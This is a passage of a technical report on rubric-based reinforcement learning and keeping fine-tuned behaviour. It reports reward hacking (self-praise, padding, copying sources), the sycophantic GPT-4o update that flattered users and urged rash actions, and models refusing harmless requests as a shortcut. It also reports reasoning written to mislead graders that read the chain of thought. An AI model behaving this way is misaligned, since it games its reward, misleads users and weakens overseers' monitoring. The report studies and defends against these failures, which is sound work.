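Strong judges are expensive to use on every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. A developer can train with the cheaper judge, have the stronger one periodically grade a small test set, and stop training when the stronger judge's scores peak. Stopping there would have avoided most of the decline in the medical run that peaked at step 240.

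The regrading in *OPD Before RL* suggests an easier improvement. The same judge model recognised empty claims once its prompt warned about them and asked for supporting quotations. Requiring quotations suits the bank's citation rule, but quotations can't prove that a reply contains no refund promise, because a compliant reply has no promise to quote. To check for refund promises, the judge would have to quote any sentence that might be one and explain why it isn't.

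Negative criteria address gaps in the rubric by penalising padding, false claims or self-praise. Two fixed criteria used by He and colleagues stopped their model from padding answers with claims of compliance. But in the medical run, the model became less compliant with prohibitions, which suggests that a negative criterion needs enough weight for the penalty to exceed the reward gained through the forbidden behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues propose giving such criteria more weight, but they didn't test this. Negative criteria also can't cover every way an answer could become misleading or tedious, so the bank would still need to read samples during training.

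### Leaving out criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* removes a new random selection of criteria from each rubric at each step before calculating the reward. All answers to a prompt in a given step are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Tests always use the full rubric.

The table shows Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600 for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the best score from the whole run in brackets.

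| Training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2% (31.2%) | 50.4% (67.5%) |
| About 30% of criteria removed | 29.2% (30.9%) | 56.8% (69.4%) |
| About 50% of criteria removed | 30.1% (31.5%) | 57.4% (69.8%) |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. Peak scores were close with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain much less from it. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than the full rubric did. Nearly all of these comparisons rest on single runs.

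Duplicate criteria weaken the method, because the policy still earns credit from one when the other is removed. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Block dropout puts criteria with similar wording in a group and removes the whole group at once, which raises the chance of removing both to 50%. It improved the late scores in both subjects at every model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

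For the bank, removing rules at random is risky. Its overdraft question has four applicable criteria, and the method always keeps at least three, so it would leave out the refund rule in about a quarter of steps. The four replies would then earn 1.0, 0.83, 1.0 and 0.17. C, which promises a refund, would tie with A for the highest reward, each with an advantage of +0.73. Other steps would discourage the promise, but there is no reason to ever reward it. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria as an extension they haven't explored. The bank could always keep its five rules and apply dropout only to criteria about the quality of the explanation.

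### Revising the rubric during training

A developer can also add criteria as new problems appear. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, automate this with a method called OnlineRubrics. For each training prompt:

1. The current policy and a comparison model each write eight answers. The comparison model can be the original model or the policy from the previous step.
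2. A language model compares the answers in pairs and looks for important differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns these differences into weighted criteria and removes duplicates.
4. The judge grades the current answers against the original and new criteria together.

In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards an answer that mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same full marks as one without it. Comparing the two answers could produce a criterion that penalises irrelevant detail.

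The method has a theoretical motivation. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric covers only some of them, the error in the average training update satisfies

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] · Σ |w_omitted|

The left side is the distance between the update the developer would want and the one the rubric produces. The first factor on the right measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its weights, and the second is the total importance of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the maximum error. The formula doesn't cover how errors build up over many steps, and it assumes the new criteria are correct.

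OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on a range of tests of answer quality and general ability, which provide only indirect evidence about whether SFT behaviour is preserved. The design could be adapted to preserve that behaviour by using the frozen SFT checkpoint as the comparison model. If the checkpoint cites the policy page and the model being trained doesn't, the comparison would expose the difference. Comparing against the model from the previous step could miss a gradual decline, because neighbouring versions would behave almost identically.

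The language model that writes the criteria would need access to the bank's rules. Without them, if the new reply promised a refund and the old one didn't, the model might rate offering refunds as more helpful and add a criterion that rewards it.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics while training an agent that searches for sources and writes long reports. After the agent has written several answers to a question, GPT-4.1 reads them and suggests positive criteria for useful new content and negative ones for bad habits. For example, if the agent copies passages word for word from its sources to improve its citation score, a new negative criterion can penalise the copying.

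Reinforcement learning from an SFT checkpoint raised the agent's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, with improvements on all four. This gain reflects the whole stage, which included separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of revising the rubric. The benchmarks mostly measure report quality and can't show whether every habit from SFT survived.

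To limit the amount of grading, the system deletes an added criterion when all the answers get the same score on it, and keeps the added criteria whose scores vary most between answers. Like the filters for non-discriminative criteria discussed earlier, this would discard an added rule that every reply already follows. The initial criteria remain throughout training, so the bank should include its five rules among them.

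### Detecting an exploit early

Detection methods are hard to test on ordinary training runs because nobody knows exactly when the exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed with a fault deliberately planted in the reward. The policy, Qwen3-4B, receives its normal rubric score, plus a 0.5 bonus whenever its answer contains a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Tracking the score and the bonus separately shows when the bonus starts to rise without a matching gain in quality.

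| Feature that earned the bonus | Start of exploitation, instruction following | Start of exploitation, health |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | None seen |
| Blessings and good wishes | None seen | Step 68 |

The policy found a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise was initially more common in poor answers, which may explain why it took so long to spread. The bank could likewise check its early training data to see which lapses tend to occur in its highest-scoring replies.

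Self-praise still did harm when it started late. HealthBench scores rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with the normal reward but fell to 36.1 when self-praise earned the bonus. On IFBench, the score fell from 31.7 to 23.7. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, would have missed the damage, because the model trained to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5 there, compared with 10.3 before training.

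Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. It sees the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and estimates when the exploitation began. The best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps over six runs. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. All six runs contained an exploit, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Real faults in a judge may also be subtler than a planted bonus.

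Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each question, and measure how probable the policy would find those answers with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, its correlation with the panel's rubric score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing around the time the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising. The bank could use the gap as an inexpensive signal for when to stop training.

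However, Δ depends on the rubric, so it misses whatever the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the end, although the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric. To catch that kind of loss, the bank would have to compare the current policy's replies with the SFT checkpoint's on qualities that no criterion covers.

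## What developers report from deployed models

Developers' accounts of their own products cover much larger training runs than the experiments above and show how people react to the results. But developers seldom publish a control run, and they choose what to disclose. OpenAI explained a failed ChatGPT update after the public had seen it, whereas a fault that staff catch during training may never become known. Technical reports, by contrast, mostly describe methods the developer decided to keep.

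### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its account in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, just after it withdrew the update, and added more technical detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

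OpenAI makes such updates with SFT followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. Staff test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model.

The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. An answer sampled during training has no user rating, so OpenAI presumably trained a model to predict ratings, though it didn't describe this step.

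OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thought this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on user ratings and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. But OpenAI described these ratings in its first post as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, so it isn't clear how new this use of them was.

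A primary signal that limits flattery can stop doing so if its weight is reduced, even if no one removes it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid reply leads by 0.14. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply leads by 0.02, although neither signal's scores have changed. If 10% of replies are flattering at the start and β is 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy gives 2.7% flattering replies at the 80% weight and 11.9% at the 60% weight.

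### Why the tests missed it

Results from OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that work part of the release process. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

Expert testers came closest to detecting the sycophancy, though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for it. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.

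OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update, so the company launched it despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the updated model on those same ratings. The test was therefore not a proper held-out check, since a model that had learned to please raters would be expected to do well on it.

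The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem quickly, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It also said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. OpenAI did not commit in either post to dropping user ratings from the reward.

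Anthropic has committed to an earlier check, reviewing a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with Claude's constitution, and to describing the process in its published Risk Reports. The review targets conflicts that Claude can detect. A signal like OpenAI's user ratings might pass, because rewarding answers that people like doesn't obviously conflict with any principle.

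### Would a flattery criterion have caught it?

OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company could have used that rule as a release test, a reward criterion, or both.

A release test for flattery would very probably have caught the fault, since it was obvious within days of launch. If the share of flattering replies had doubled from 10% to 20%, for example, a test of 500 prompts per version would have shown a gap more than four times its standard error.

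It is less certain whether a criterion in the reward would have prevented the problem. In the example above, a penalty of 0.1 for flattery would lower the rate from 11.9% to 4.8%. But if a later update raised the weight of user ratings to 60%, the rate would rise to about 20% even with the same penalty. OpenAI would have had to recheck the penalty whenever it changed another part of the reward. A gate would avoid this problem, but it needs a clear line between acceptable warmth and flattery.

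The rubric would also have been hard to word. A reply that encourages someone to quit their job in a rage would meet a criterion such as "does not praise the user excessively". Covering the fault as OpenAI described it would take several criteria, for false reassurance, anger and rash decisions as well as praise. Some of the harm may also build up over a conversation. OpenAI said it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and a judge that grades one reply at a time would miss these changes.

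Finally, the judge would have to detect sycophancy. Language model judges often preferred sycophantic answers in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, so OpenAI would have needed to check its judge against human verdicts before relying on it.

### Several changes in one release

The case is weak evidence about which change caused the damage. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change may have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the fault may have come from their combination. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but it published no such comparison.

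The case also doesn't compare a preference model with a rubric. OpenAI didn't say what its primary signal was, and it could have included both. Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons that train an ordinary preference model, because each user rates a single answer and chooses whether to rate at all. The users who do may not be typical.

This may not have been a behaviour regression in the sense used here, because OpenAI compared the new release with the previous one, not with the SFT checkpoint from which the new release's reinforcement learning began. If that checkpoint was already more sycophantic than the previous release, reinforcement learning may have failed to correct the sycophancy rather than caused it. The reward is still the more likely cause, given OpenAI's account.

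### How Microsoft combined its rewards

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes training with both rubrics and a preference model. The company first trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on answers from all three and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

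Its preference model takes several answers to the same prompt and predicts the score, from 1 to 5, that human annotators would give each one. Scores for answers later in the list are noisier, so the system runs the model once per answer and puts a different answer first each time. The reward is the predicted probability that the first answer would get a 5. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward always lies between 0 and 1.

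The helpfulness and safety specialist learned from the following rewards:

| Behaviour | Rubrics and checks | Role of the preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Programs for exact constraints, and a judge's yes-or-no verdict on each atomic criterion | Secondary, for general quality |
| Safety | Judges of policy compliance, willingness to help, and tone | Counts only if the answer complies with policy |
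| Honesty | A judge of correctness and confidence | None stated |
| Style | Judges that give 0, 1 or 2 points | Used alongside the judges |

Microsoft AI uses a safety gate that gives the lowest possible reward to any answer that breaks the policy, however well written. In an audit, the preference model still gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of answers that broke the policy, which supports using a gate instead of adding the scores together. The audit doesn't show how well the preference model separates good answers from bad ones, since compliant answers may have reached 3 even more often.

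The safety judges also compare each answer with the expected level of help (full help, partial help or refusal). This prevents a model from earning a high reward by refusing everything, a problem that OpenAI's researchers found with human safety data in their work on rule-based rewards.

The honesty reward protects expressions of uncertainty, which Fein and colleagues found that ordinary preference models tend to penalize. It gives the highest reward to confident correct answers, a smaller reward to hesitant correct answers, no reward or penalty for declining to answer, and the largest penalty to confident errors. Suppose these rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and −2, with −0.5 for a hesitant error. The model then maximizes its expected reward by declining when its chance of being right is below 50%, hedging between 50% and 75%, and answering confidently above 75%. The bank could use such a scale to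 keep its assistant from guessing fees.

Microsoft AI found that rubric judges pushed answers to be longer and more elaborate in style. To counter this, it used the preference model as a check on the rubric, along with a program that penalises answers that are unusually long or short for the prompt. Rubric rewards also made answers much longer in training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

Microsoft AI says, without giving figures, that its coarse style judges worked better than finer scales or rubrics for each prompt, and were harder for the policy to exploit. Gunjal and colleagues had found the opposite for medical questions, plausibly because answering them requires particular facts and writing in a pleasant style doesn't.

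### When the preference model only breaks ties

For instruction following, Microsoft AI puts its rewards in order of priority instead of gating them. The preference model affects training only when all the answers in a group score the same on following the instructions, so a reply can't make up for a broken rule with a high preference score. In the bank's example, the four replies have different rubric scores, so the preference scores would have no effect. Reply C, which promises a refund, would get −0.73, as it does under the rubric alone.

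This protection can mean that the preference model rarely affects training. If the bank's assistant follows each of five rules 96% of the time, independently, only about 20% of groups of eight replies contain no lapse. Microsoft AI typically samples 128 answers per prompt, and almost every group of that size would contain a lapse. The assistant would learn nothing about kindness until it followed the rules almost perfectly. A gate makes more use of the preference model, because it allows the compliant replies in a group to be compared on their preference scores even when other replies break a rule.

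The recipe's prompt filter could also make it harder to preserve existing behaviour. Microsoft AI typically discards prompts on which more than 80% of answers succeed, since they provide little signal. It first samples 16 answers to each prompt and continues only if between 5% and 80% succeed. Suppose the bank applied this filter to its refund rule, which the assistant follows 99% of the time. Fewer than two prompts in 100,000 would pass. The filter makes sense for learning difficult mathematics, but the bank should exempt its five rules because the filter would remove nearly every prompt that could correct an occasional lapse in learned behaviour.

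### What the final round of training eroded

The last stage of the Microsoft recipe is the closest to the bank's situation because it starts from a fine-tuned model. This stage aimed to improve safety and style and reduce needless refusals. Microsoft AI found that the training slowly weakened reasoning on complex tasks unless it kept some science and coding problems in the mix and allowed answers of up to 128,000 tokens. The model had just learned this reasoning during SFT, where science and coding made up 56% of the examples.

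Here a large developer reports firsthand that reinforcement learning can erode what SFT taught. The developer responded by continuing to train the threatened ability, using a reward specific to that ability. For the bank, that means including fraud reports and questions about fees in the training prompts even if the assistant already handles them well.

However, Microsoft AI doesn't give the size of the decline or report a run of the final round with a different reward, so readers can't tell whether the preference model, the rubric judges or the change of subject caused the decline.

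Fine-tuning caused forgetting too. When a run collapsed, going back to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the weights had sometimes gone wrong many steps before the collapse. Instead, the company often fine-tuned an earlier model on answers from the unstable run and resumed reinforcement learning from there. This fine-tuning could make the model lose its ability to handle long documents, so the company mixed in older training data. The bank should therefore keep its original SFT data as well as its checkpoints, in case it has to rebuild the assistant.

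### KL penalties in current recipes

The training objective in Microsoft AI's report has no KL penalty, which is unusual for a recipe with a learned reward. DeepSeek-AI, for example, kept a small penalty for R1. OpenAI did not mention a KL penalty in either post about GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether it used one.

Microsoft AI does limit how far a single round of updates can move the policy. With its usual settings, the objective stops rewarding a rise in a token's probability once that probability reaches between 2.5 and 5 times its value under the policy that wrote the answers. The limit is not measured from the SFT checkpoint, so a token could go from 2% to 5% in one round and to 12.5% in the next without exceeding the tighter limit. Over thousands of steps, the limit keeps training stable but does not keep the model close to its fine-tuned behaviour.

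The company also adjusts this limit to keep the policy's choices varied. That can prevent the model from settling on one way of answering, but it applies to all tokens alike and can't protect a particular habit. In this recipe, preserving fine-tuned behaviour depends mostly on the choice of prompts and rewards.

### A reward made of scripts

OpenAI took a simpler approach to a related problem in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*. The dataset, IH-Challenge, trains a model to put system instructions first, followed by those from the developer, the user and outside tools. This order matters to the bank because a customer may tell the assistant to ignore its refund rule.

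An earlier version from 2024 used language models as judges, while IH-Challenge uses deliberately simple tasks that short programs can grade. OpenAI made the change because judges can misclassify a failure to follow a complicated instruction as a failure to respect the ranking, conflicts between instructions are often a matter of opinion, and models learn shortcuts such as refusing harmless requests.

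According to OpenAI, an internal model called GPT-5 Mini-R got better at ranking instructions while its general abilities stayed largely intact. The Decoder does not mention a preference model in its account of the training. The result suggests that training on criteria checked by code can improve one behaviour without much damage elsewhere. However, OpenAI was reporting on its own unreleased model, and preserving general abilities is a looser standard than preserving a particular habit from SFT.

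### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes guidelines for the safety documents that OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to the paraphrase in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's reasoning.

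OpenAI's guideline against grading the chain of thought is meant to keep the reasoning informative. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that if the reward depends on what the reasoning looks like, the model may learn to write misleading reasoning that scores well. In that post, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken the guideline in some training runs for recent models by letting graders see the chain of thought. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

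Under the guideline, a rubric can't include any criterion that a grader can check only by reading the reasoning. The bank couldn't reward its assistant for consulting the right row of the fee table in its chain of thought. It could instead require the reply to name both the account and the fee, so that the grader has the evidence in the reply. The grader could also still use the action log, because it records what the assistant did.

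Habits in a model's reasoning are harder to protect. On a strict reading, the guideline would forbid even the language reward that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used, although a program that counts Greek letters is much harder to exploit than a judge. Microsoft AI uses a similar reward, modelled on DeepSeek's, that subtracts 0.0025 for each non-English word in the chain of thought, up to a total of 0.5. The company uses it to keep training stable, having found that mixed-language reasoning coincided with growing numerical differences between its training and answer-generating systems. A model that SFT had taught to reason in Greek would reach the full 0.5 penalty after 200 words, so this reward would discourage the habit.

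A developer who follows the guideline can still measure the reasoning in a held-out check, as long as the result doesn't feed into the reward. This check is necessary even when graders see only the answer, because GRPO applies the answer's advantage to the chain of thought as well, so rewarding the answer still changes how the model reasons. The developer can also use a KL penalty or replay SFT examples, since neither requires a grader to read the reasoning.
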